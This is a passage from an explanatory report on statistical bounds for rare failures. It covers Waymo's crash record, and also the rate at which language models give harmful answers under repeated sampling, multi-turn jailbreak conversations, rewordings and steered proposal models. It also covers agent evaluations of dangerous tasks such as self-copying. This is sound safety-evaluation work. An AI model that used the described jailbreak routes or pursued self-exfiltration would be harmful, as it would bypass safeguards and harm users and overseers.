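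The more Waymo's cars reduce fatal crashes, the fewer miles it takes to show the reduction. If they have cut fatal crashes by 80%, a record of about 285 million miles has an 87% chance of showing a significant difference at the 5% level. If they have halved them, it takes about 880 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing one. Waymo (2026) put its pace in June at more than 4 million miles a week, at which the fleet would reach 880 million miles in about three years. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles is for a much smaller improvement of 20%.

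### The IIHS count

Teoh and colleagues also made their own comparison for crashes of every severity. Companies had to report even trivial contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, while people often do not report real crashes to the police. The researchers reduced 1,692 federal reports from 2021 to 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then removed those off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. They read the companies' descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% and counted every maybe as a yes, which biases the comparison against the driverless cars.

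Driverless Waymos had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, but this estimate is based on two crashes. They were hit from behind 40% less often, with an interval that just includes no difference.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the Waymo rate was higher than the human one, by 3% in the paper and 4% in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin figure comes from two crashes in a little over half a million miles. An exact interval around it runs from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, so the figure gives no reason to think Austin was different. Waymo has since driven 21 million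 miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

### Choosing the human benchmark

The choice of human benchmark can affect the result more than the statistical interval does. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71 for the same outcome, more than five times as high. Some of the gap arises because Waymo divides the police count by 0.68 to correct for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. The larger part probably arises because Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive, mostly in dense districts with many crashes, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area.

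Waymo's weighting is better suited to estimating what would have happened if people had driven those miles, but the benchmark changes when the service does. The human benchmark for serious crashes fell from 0.23 to 0.21 per million miles between the March and June updates as Waymo's driving shifted. Even with the much lower IIHS benchmark, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was 76% below the human rate, so the choice of benchmark does not reverse the conclusion there. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

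Other mismatches are harder to adjust for. Human mileage data combine daytime driving with night driving, when crash rates are higher, and drunk drivers with sober ones. The comparison is therefore with the average of all human driving, and a driverless car could beat that average while being much less safe than a careful driver. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the average includes old cars without modern automatic braking. But in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, the company's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and still had 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

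An empty car also has no occupants to injure, and 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos that crashed in the IIHS sample were empty. Waymo responds that empty cars cannot explain most of the drop in injury crashes, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board and airbag crashes fell by about as much.

These comparisons don't cover cities where the cars have barely driven. Waymo operates in more than ten cities but publishes results for five, none of which gets much snow. Similar results in five cities make good results in a sixth more likely. Atlanta, which Waymo added in June 2026, fitted the pattern, with 86% fewer injury crashes in its first 5.4 million miles. A certificate for a sixth city would still need an argument that its roads and weather present nothing new.

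### Failures that an average conceals

Waymo's cars in Austin also illegally passed stopped school buses. In January 2026, bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*, relaying a TechCrunch report, described federal inquiries into the violations, including one that the National Transportation Safety Board had opened after about 20 reported incidents in Austin. Waymo had driven fewer than 16 million miles there by the end of March, so the violations came to more than one per million miles, a higher rate than its injury crashes in the city. The violations do not count as crashes, so they do not affect the published reduction.

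This failure should be measured per encounter with a stopped school bus, not per mile. The failure rate is the share of those encounters in which the car does not stop. It cannot be calculated from mileage without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. A fleet could fail in a large share of these encounters and still have a very low injury rate per mile for years, because the encounters are a small part of all driving and most violations do not injure a child.

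Stopping in the wrong place is a second weakness of this kind. In October 2025 a routing error took a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo leaves crashes like this one, in which nothing hit its car, out of its comparison because police records do not list vehicles that were not hit, and counting such crashes only for Waymo would be unfair. The rule is reasonable, but it excludes a type of harm that an overcautious car is particularly likely to cause.

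Understanding AI read the reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and most of the few mistakes that the review attributes to Waymo were badly placed or overly long stops. This is consistent with the company's breakdown by type of crash, in which injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. No one has shown the 82% average to be wrong, but it combines very large improvements in some situations with modest ones in others.

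### Miles driven by earlier software

Waymo pools the miles driven by every version of its software because smaller samples have less statistical power. A bound from the pooled record therefore describes the average of those versions, weighted by distance, rather than the version now on the road. Waymo approves each new release through a separate internal review before deployment.

One quarter of driving is nearly enough to show that recent software has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. Between the March and June updates, the fleet drove 50.7 million miles. The number of serious crashes implied by Waymo's percentages stayed at three, while the number expected from human drivers rose from 50 to 58. With no new serious crashes, the 95% upper bound for the quarter alone is 0.06 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. The count could still rise, because Waymo leaves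 a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report. A release that ran for only two weeks, or about 8 million miles, could not pass such a test, because human drivers would have no serious crash over that distance about 18% of the time.

Deaths cannot be separated this way, because even the pooled record is too short. The assessor must then estimate the chance that an update made the system less safe. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version met some limit, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. The chance that either judgment is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the new version meets the limit before it has driven a mile. After five such updates with no new evidence, that minimum falls to 45%.

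The record of past updates can support that 90%. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers, close to their own 68%, and infer that Waymo has stayed about as safe as its technology changed. This is good evidence about ordinary crashes, but an update that added one fatal crash per 100 million miles would barely change those percentages.

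### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strigini and colleagues reworked the RAND problem by asking how much road miles can add to the confidence an assessor already had. Strigini considers this more realistic, because nobody puts a car on the road without design work and testing that give some reason to trust it. But Bayes' rule requires a full prior distribution, and no assessor can honestly supply one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of a prior and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with that part.

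Let L be the limit, set at the human rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The assessor states one belief, that the car's rate is no more than some lower rate ε, with confidence θ. For example, ε could be a tenth of L and θ could be 50%. Infinitely many priors are consistent with this belief. The method is to find the one that gives the least confidence, after n miles without a fatal crash, that the car's rate is no higher than L.

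The favourable share of belief, θ, has to lie somewhere between zero and ε. A clean record is least likely at the top of that range, so the worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε. The remaining 1 − θ does most damage just above L. There it counts against the car, while the rate is still as low as an unacceptable rate can be, so that the clean record does as little as possible to rule it out. With only two possible rates left, Bayes' rule gives

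confidence after n clean miles = θe^(−nε) / [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−nL)]

The odds in the car's favour therefore grow by a factor of e^(n(L − ε)). Solving for n gives the distance needed to reach 95% confidence.

| Confidence before driving that the rate is at most a tenth of the human one | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that it is no higher than the human one |
|---|---|
| 90% | 38 million |
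| 50% | 148 million |
| 10% | 259 million |
| 1% | 380 million |

The classical zero-failure bound requires 136 million miles for the same limit. An assessor with strong prior evidence can accept far less driving, but a sceptical one should insist on more, so the classical figure is less cautious than it may appear. The table supports Strigini's remark that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it". Someone still has to justify the initial 90% or 50% confidence with evidence from simulations, engineering analysis and earlier versions of the car.

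To handle crashes, the assessor must also state a minimum crash rate above zero. If a rate of zero is allowed, the worst prior after a fatal crash is one that puts all the favourable belief at zero, which the crash then rules out because a perfect car could not have had one. A minimum above zero is easy to defend for a car, since other drivers will sometimes run into it whatever it does.

Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that Waymo's fatal crash rate lies between a quarter and a half of the human rate. After two fatal crashes in 220 million miles, the assessor can be at least 71% confident that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If the floor of the range is a tenth of the human rate instead of a quarter, that figure falls to 44%, below the initial 50%. The lower floor lets the worst-case prior put the initial 50% belief on an extremely safe car, for which two fatal crashes would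 be surprising. Allowing for a safer car therefore lowers the assessor's confidence. This is a weakness of the method when failures are few, and it makes the choice of floor as important as the mileage.

### Failures that come in clusters

All of these calculations treat the miles as independent, but cars in one fleet run the same software and can fail together. A thousand cars that share a fault do not provide a thousand separate tests of it. In early April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed.

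A simple model shows the effect on a clean record. Suppose the overall failure rate is p, but the chance of failure in the mile after a failure is r, which is much larger than p. For the overall rate to remain p, failures must begin less often after a clean mile, with probability p(1 − r)/(1 − p). The chance of n clean miles is then

(1 − p) × [1 − p(1 − r)/(1 − p)]^(n−1)

which for small p is close to e^(−np(1 − r)). If r is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the record contains only a tenth as much evidence as its length suggests. The 275 million miles of the RAND calculation become 2.75 billion. As r approaches 1, the chance of a clean record approaches 1 − p however long the test lasts, so even a very long record says almost nothing.

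Nobody knows r for a fault that has never appeared, but an assessor can include that uncertainty in the conservative calculation. The assessor in the table who starts at 50% confidence reaches 95% after 148 million clean miles. If that assessor also allows a one-in-ten chance that an unacceptable car's failures would cluster so tightly that its record would almost certainly be clean anyway, the same miles give only 84% confidence. Confidence peaks at about 85% at 200 million clean miles, then slowly declines. Beyond that point, a good car, whose failures do not cluster, would be increasingly likely to have had a fatal crash, so a record that stays clean starts to be evidence that the car is dangerous and its failures are clustered.

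## Bounding the chance of a harmful answer from a language model

Anyone testing a language model has to choose what varies from one trial to the next. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. A setting called the temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

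### What varies between trials

A tester who draws prompts at random and takes one answer to each estimates the average failure rate over those prompts. Sampling many answers to one fixed prompt instead estimates that prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that it makes the model produce the behaviour in question. The tester can also draw whole conversations. The zero-failure bound works in every case, but it covers only what the tester drew at random. For example, 300 harmless answers to one prompt bound its elicitation probability below 1% at 95% confidence, but they don't bound it for any other prompt.

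The number of answers drawn per prompt matters because many prompts lead to harmful answers only rarely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 undisguised harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. When the software always took the most probable token, Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% in the first test but reached 64% in the second, a difference between the models that the single-answer test did not detect. If a request has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer on each draw, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws.

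### Conversations drawn from a graph

People who want harmful help from a model can spread their questions over a conversation. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) bound how often this works. Their method, C3LLM, starts from 68 harmful goals, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote milder questions about people or books connected with the subject, and the researchers kept 100 of them. They linked two questions in a graph if a standard measure of similarity in meaning was between 0.4 and 0.8, so that linked questions could follow one another naturally without being near-duplicates. Each conversation has five different questions, so there are up to nine billion conversations for each goal.

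The researchers drew conversations in four ways. The simplest picks questions at random and gives each a 20% chance of carrying a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals. Two others follow a path along the edges of the graph, and one of these must end on a question similar to the harmful goal. The fourth method is adaptive. It also moves along edges, but favours questions closer to the goal after the model answers and milder ones after it refuses.

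For each goal and each way of drawing, the researchers ran 50 conversations, had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether any answer achieved the goal, and computed a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. Each trial is a whole conversation, so the calculation only requires the conversations to be independent of each other, even though questions within a conversation depend on one another and, in the adaptive version, on the model's answers. It also doesn't matter that 50 is a tiny share of nine billion, just as Waymo's small share of American mileage hardly affects its interval.

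The table gives the median 95% intervals over the 40 cybercrime goals for four of the six models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

| How the conversation is drawn | DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral Large | gpt-oss-120b | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, some with jailbreaks | 72.1% to 93.5% | 65.2% to 89.2% | 8.6% to 31.4% | 2.8% to 20.5% |
| Path through the graph | 47.2% to 75.3% | 40.3% to 69.1% | 22.9% to 50.8% | 12.3% to 37.1% |
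| Path ending near the goal | 54.3% to 81.3% | 53.3% to 80.5% | 30.9% to 59.7% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| Adaptive | 54.3% to 81.3% | 56.5% to 83.0% | 31.8% to 60.7% | 19.5% to 46.7% |

The lower bound of over 70% for the worst model is DeepSeek-R1's result with jailbreaks, which corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. Claude Sonnet 4 had only four or five in the same test, but 16 when the path ended near the goal. Jailbreaks were the most effective attack on DeepSeek-R1 and the least effective on Claude Sonnet 4. Which model is worst also depends on the distribution. Mistral Large did slightly worse than DeepSeek-R1 in the adaptive test, although the difference is much smaller than the width of the intervals.

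None of the four distributions describes ordinary users, and real attackers may do better than any of them. The lower bounds still apply to an attacker who chooses conversations freely. If conversations drawn at random succeed at least 72% of the time, then at least one conversation must succeed that often, and a skilled attacker may find it. The upper bounds do not limit such an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4 had a median interval of 0.1% to 10.6% on the chemical and biological goals under all four distributions, but the best conversation could succeed more than 10.6% of the time.

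With only 50 conversations, the upper bound on the rate of harmful conversations is 7.1% even if none of them is harmful. At 95% confidence, up to about 80 of the 1,632 intervals in the main experiment could fail to contain the true rate.

Wang and colleagues also compared their lower bounds with the rates from simpler tests. For gpt-oss-120b on cybercrime, the bound exceeded the rate for single questions by more than five percentage points in 110 of 160 combinations of goal and distribution. It exceeded the rate for fixed five-question sequences by that much in only 2 combinations. Comparing a cautious lower bound with an average understates the difference, but most of the extra risk seems to come from asking several questions in one conversation. Models that refused a question on its own often answered it after other questions, some of them unrelated.

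### A proposed certificate for regulators

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes using statistical bounds as a legal test for AI systems. A public authority would first set a maximum acceptable failure rate and a range of input variations, such as glare on a camera or changes in the wording of a prompt. The developer would then compute an upper bound on the failure rate over that range and pass if the bound did not exceed the limit. Setting the limit first prevents developers from choosing a standard that suits their results, whatever statistical method they use.

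Levy and Perl recommend a method that starts with a single input, such as a picture of a pedestrian. It makes many slightly altered copies and records the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer to each. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a transformation, the curve gives the probability that confidence in a wrong answer will exceed a set threshold. The method repeats this for randomly chosen inputs, averages the probabilities and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

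Their worked example is an automatic braking camera, for which they report no measurements. They take aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, ask for 99% confidence, and write that the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the necessary number of samples in advance, but they don't give the number. Even if every estimated probability is zero, the developer would need 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images to bring the bound on the average down to one in a billion. At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. A tester who altered each image once at random and scored the result as right or wrong could instead use the exact bound, which requires 4.6 billion images without an error, or 77 minutes at the same speed.

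Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and might keep sufficiently safe systems off the market. At their own target, it would exclude every system. Even the exact bound would not show on its own whether a system meets the target, because the target is a rate per hour and the test gives a rate per altered image. Comparing the two requires knowing how many images the camera handles in an hour and how many it must misread before the car fails to brake.

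The bell curve is a harder problem because a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from its centre, and a few thousand scores are too few to check whether the curve still fits there. In earlier work that Levy and Perl cite, the method's estimates came within 1% of exact results for small collision-avoidance networks. For language models given text with random typing errors, the method in one case estimated 94.44% robustness when the true figure was 94.61%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion limit.

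The scores for typing errors also often failed the test for a bell curve, and Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee does not hold when this happens. They suggest using variations whose scores do fit a bell curve, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. The certificate would then no longer cover typing errors, which users often make.

### The number of answers before an unsafe one

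Many chatbots let users ask for a new answer as often as they like. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates how many answers a prompt can receive before the first unsafe one. If each answer independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, a user can request 105 answers before the chance of having seen an unsafe one passes 10%.

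The elicitation probability of a new prompt is unknown, so the researchers train a model to predict this limit from the prompt's text. They then correct the predictions with conformal prediction, which checks a predictor against data it has not seen. They sample answers to a separate set of calibration prompts and measure the share of prompts whose first unsafe answer comes before the predicted limit. The correction sets the limits as high as possible while keeping that share at or below 10%. If new prompts come from the same distribution, the corrected limits will hold for about 90% of them. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but the limits may then be too low to be useful.

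Sampling every prompt until an unsafe answer appears could take millions of draws. The tester instead chooses at random which calibration prompts to sample at length and gives them extra weight, so a prompt with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times. The tester must fix the number of draws before seeing any answers, because stopping early on prompts that look safe would bias the count.

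Large weights weaken the guarantee. With 20,000 calibration prompts, and allowing a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration set, the paper's formula guarantees 87% coverage if no prompt counts more than once. If some prompts count ten times, the guarantee falls to 72%.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring toxic language. A small Llama model generated about 30 million completions from the first halves of these sentences, and a classifier marked the toxic ones. The corrected limits held for close to 90% of new prompts. The uncorrected limits were too cautious, and a cruder way of allocating the draws gave invalid limits when the budget was small.

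The guarantee allows answers to the same prompt to depend on one another, as they do when an attacker adjusts each attempt to the last reply. But later attackers have to behave like those in the calibration data, and the 90% is an average over prompts. If 5% of prompts are dangerous and the limit is wrong for all of them and for 5% of the rest, the overall error rate is 9.75%, which satisfies the guarantee. An operator also can't pick the prompts with the highest limits and expect 90% of those limits to hold, because this selection favours prompts for which the predictor was too optimistic.

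### Drawing answers from a more harmful model

If a harmful answer comes up once in a million draws, ordinary sampling needs millions of draws to measure its rate. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing from a second model, called the proposal, which gives harmful answers much more often. Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives the answer x, let q(x) be the proposal's probability of the same answer, and let h(x) be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Then

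failure rate = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The tester draws k answers from the proposal, gives each harmful one the weight p(x)/q(x), adds up the weights and divides by k. The weights are easy to calculate if the tester can read the model's token probabilities, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

In the following example, the tested model gives harmful answers at a combined rate of one in 10,000. For simplicity, it can give only two harmful answers, each of a different kind.

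| Answer | Tested model | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first kind | 0.001% | 5% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00002 |
| Harmful, second kind | 0.009% | 45% | 0.0002 | 0.0001% | 90 |
| Harmless | 99.99% | 50% | 0 in the sum | about 50% | 0 in the sum |

With the good proposal, about 250 of 500 draws are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, which equals the true rate of one in 10,000. Its standard error is about 4.5% of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need five million draws for the same precision, and 500 ordinary draws would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

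The poor proposal also gives about 250 harmful answers in 500 draws, but almost always of the first kind. In 99.95% of tests, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about one in 100,000, which is ten times too low. In the other 0.05%, a single answer of the second kind, with a weight of 90, raises the estimate to 18%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible tests is exactly right, but the data from a test that gives the low figure contain no sign of the error.

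Angell and colleagues build their proposals with activation steering. They compare a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then add the average difference to its activity as it writes, which makes it less likely to refuse. To keep the proposal close to the tested model, they can mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the tested model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

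The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate elicitation probabilities around one in 10,000. The saving is much smaller than in the example because a real proposal produces less even weights. The comparison also left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers had contained no harm, so it checks the method only where harm is common enough to observe directly. For one request to the Phi-4 model, the paper reports an elicitation probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which no ordinary sample of a practical size could confirm.

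Importance sampling formally requires only that the proposal can give every harmful answer the tested model can. Mixing in some of the tested model's probabilities at each token ensures this, but the weights can still be enormous. If the tested model contributes 10% of the mixture at every token, the weight of a 100-token answer can in principle reach 10¹⁰⁰. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes how small differences between the two models accumulate. If the proposal gives each token of a 100-token answer 10% less probability than the tested model does, the weight of that answer is more than 10,000.

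Yang and colleagues train the proposal distribution by altering the tested model's weights, and they check for unstable importance weights during training. They tried this on more than 300 events whose probabilities they had estimated independently, some as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events defined by the presence of particular tokens, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used for training. Estimates from 128 answers could still be off by a factor of about 16 at the 95th percentile. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show whether a system meets a limit it is close to. They used small models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates takes so much sampling.

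*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities of rare outputs without building a proposal model. The method starts with one completion, cuts it at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change according to a score. Over many steps this moves the sample towards extreme scores, and a statistical correction recovers their original probabilities. The researchers tested the method on a tiny model trained on children's stories, with a very hard-to-read story as the rare event. Using about 400 million tokens, it reached probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling did with the same number. Doubling the length of the runs still changed some of the lowest estimates substantially, so the researchers trust them only for their order of magnitude.

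Many of the extreme stories were barely text. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which the readability formula treated as a very long word. Harm is also harder to search for than readability because most answers contain none, so the search has no score to improve on. Dorman and colleagues recommend finding a smoother substitute score that rises as an answer gets closer to being harmful. When Yang and colleagues tried this kind of search on their own events, it found none of the events with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

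Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also sample only from the tested model, but they regularly shift their sampling budget towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in harm. This avoids training a proposal distribution, but the method still depends on recognising from the beginning of an answer that it is likely to end in harm.

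These methods can greatly improve an estimate without improving the guaranteed upper bound. To guard against a missed kind of harm, the tester needs an upper limit W on the weight of any answer. If a given kind of harmful answer doesn't appear in k draws, the rule of three limits its probability to 3/k under the proposal, and therefore to 3W/k under the tested model. But W is at least 1, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 in both models. The guarantee is therefore never better than the 3/k from ordinary sampling, unless the tester has independent reason to believe that the proposal covers the harm.

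### Searching the tree of possible answers

A tester can also look for harmful answers directly and add up their probabilities. All possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and Nazeri and colleagues search it for branches that lead to harm. They count an answer as harmful if its beginning is harmful, whatever follows, so the search can stop there and add the probability of every answer that starts that way. Because the branches don't overlap, the total for those found so far is a lower bound on the failure rate. This bound holds with certainty, so it needs no confidence level.

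The search favours probable branches on which the model's internal activity resembles its activity on harmful answers. This resemblance may be misleading, but any harmful branch the search misses could only have raised the total, so the total is still a lower bound on the failure rate. In the earlier example, a search that found only the first kind of harmful answer would give a correct lower bound of one in 100,000, whereas the poor proposal would give an estimate of about one in 100,000, which is ten times too low.

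Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three acids. Within a limit of 1,000 tokens, they sampled about 70 ordinary answers. None was harmful, which gave an interval of 0% to 5.2% for the rate of harmful answers. Within the same limit, the search showed that the rate was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. The true rate could lie anywhere between that lower bound and 5.2%, which is more than 100,000 times higher. The search is therefore useful for proving that a model is capable of harm and for supplying retraining examples, but it cannot certify that harm is rare.

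These figures apply at temperature 1 when the software samples each token from the ten most probable. At temperature 0.2, the lower bound was 3.76 × 10⁻¹⁹. A certificate for one setting therefore does not cover a product sold with a different setting.

*BEAVER* (2025) describes a search that gives lower and upper limits on a model's failure rate. It repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished answer and sorts finished answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The failure rate is at least the total probability of the unacceptable answers and at most that total plus the probability of everything still unfinished. Both limits hold no matter when the search stops. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the search has to sort answers that account for all but a millionth of the total probability. Even if the likeliest token has a 90% probability at every step, the answer made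 up of these tokens has a probability of less than 3 in 100,000 after 100 tokens. The remaining probability is spread over a vast number of other answers, so this approach suits short or highly predictable answers.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) makes the probability of harm manageable to calculate by limiting the depth of the tree of possible answers and the number of tokens at each branching point. It labels the ends of the tree as harmful or harmless and works backwards, giving each branching point the average of the values that follow it, weighted by their probabilities. The value at the prompt is the exact probability of harm for the reduced tree. It excludes harmful answers outside that tree, so a value of zero would not show that the full model is safe.

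### The same average with different failures

Two models can have the same failure rate but pose very different risks. Suppose users send 10,000 different requests, all equally often. One model gives a harmful answer to every request with probability one in 10,000. The other always gives a harmful answer to one of the requests and never to the rest. A test that draws requests at random and takes one answer to each cannot distinguish the two models, however long it runs. Ordinary users would also see harmful answers at the same rate from both.

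Two models can both give harmful answers to one in 10,000 randomly chosen requests, yet differ in how an attacker could exploit them. Suppose the first has a one in 10,000 chance of answering any request harmfully. An attacker who repeats a request 10,000 times then has a 63% chance of success, and a limit on repeated requests would largely prevent this. Suppose the second always answers one in 10,000 requests harmfully and never the rest. An attacker has to search for a request that works, but once someone has found and shared it, it works every time. The difference grows if serious harm requires several harmful answers in a row. The probability of three harmful answers to the same randomly chosen request is one in a trillion for the first model and one in 10,000 for the second.

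Testers can detect some of this concentration by drawing several answers to each prompt, as Angell and colleagues did. But the average over a test set does not rule out a bad prompt outside it, and a small change of wording can be enough to reach one. Angell and colleagues also had another language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the refusals. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Llama-3.1-8B's elicitation probability at 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. For the worst of the 25 rewordings it was 28%, about two million times higher. A handful of answers is enough to check the 28% figure, but the probability for the original request is too low to check by ordinary sampling. Anyone can try 25 rewordings, so a bound on the original request offers little protection against a person who wants the harmful answer.

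## Inferring the risk of a long campaign from forty failed attempts

Some harms that AI developers test for take many steps, such as a model copying itself to another computer and running there. Developers test for them by running an agent, which is a language model that software connects to tools and prompts repeatedly until it finishes or gives up. The aim is to bound the probability that the agent succeeds, so a clean record here means that the agent failed in every run.

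Running the whole task from the start reveals little about its later stages, because most runs end early. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, describes a Gemini model that seemed bad at reusing earlier results. In most of its failed runs, the model had never reached the point where it had anything to reuse. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore divided dangerous tasks into milestones. They started the agent at each milestone from a prepared state, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and multiplied the results. For four milestones,

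success rate for the whole task = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where each p is the probability of passing that milestone after passing all the earlier ones.

Splitting a task into milestones and testing each one separately gives a more precise estimate of how often an agent completes the task. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* gives the example of an agent that passes each of two milestones one time in 20, and so completes the task one time in 400. In 100 runs from the start, about 95 end at the first milestone and give no information about the second. Testing each milestone 100 times takes about the same effort and cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of 9.5.

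### The record of 2024

One of the tasks, called "Implement paper", had four milestones. Two early Gemini models each made ten unaided runs at every milestone, and each failed all forty of its runs.

Phuong and colleagues gave each milestone its own uniform prior. After ten failures at a milestone, Bayes' rule turns that prior into a distribution with density 11(1 − p)^10 and mean 1/12. The product of four such probabilities averages (1/12)^4, or about one in 20,700. They reported the more cautious result that the product is below one in 2,700 with 97.5% probability. This is a degree of belief that depends on the prior, not a confidence bound. Getting a confidence bound of the same size from complete runs would take about 10,000 runs without a success.

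If an evaluator instead assumed that all four milestones were equally hard and put a single uniform prior on their shared probability, the same forty failures would give a limit of about one in 18,000.

### A campaign with full reset

The limit of one in 2,700 applies to one complete trial, in which the agent starts at the beginning and stops at its first failure. An agent in use might try again many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the record to bound the risk of a campaign of B attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone.

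The risk depends on what a failed attempt erases. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it must pass all four milestones in a row. The final run of four successes can end at attempt 4, attempt 5 or any later attempt up to B, which gives B − 3 possible positions. At each position, the probability of such a run is at most p₁p₂p₃p₄. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so

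P(completion within B attempts) ≤ (B − 3) × p₁p₂p₃p₄

The next step is to find the largest product that the record allows. If the runs are independent, the probability of forty failures is [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]^10. At 97.5% confidence, the record rules out every combination that makes this probability less than 2.5%. Among the combinations that remain, the product is largest when all four probabilities are equal:

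p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 8.81%, and so p⁴ ≈ 6.02 × 10⁻⁵

That is about one in 16,600, which is lower than the Bayesian limit mainly because four separate uniform priors give a lot of weight to capable agents. For a completion risk of at most 1%, B − 3 can be no more than 0.01 / (6.02 × 10⁻⁵), or 166, so the record supports a campaign of up to 169 attempts.

The formula slightly overstates the risk because a run of four successes can't begin at every attempt. An agent that passes the first milestone and fails the second has used two attempts on one start. At 8.81% per milestone, a start uses about 1.1 attempts on average, so 185 attempts contain only about 169 starts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used a computer to divide the allowed combinations into about 1.3 million small regions and bound the risk in each. This proved that the risk stays below 1% for 185 attempts. At 186 attempts, four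 equal probabilities of 8.81% give a risk just above 1%.

### The same record when progress survives

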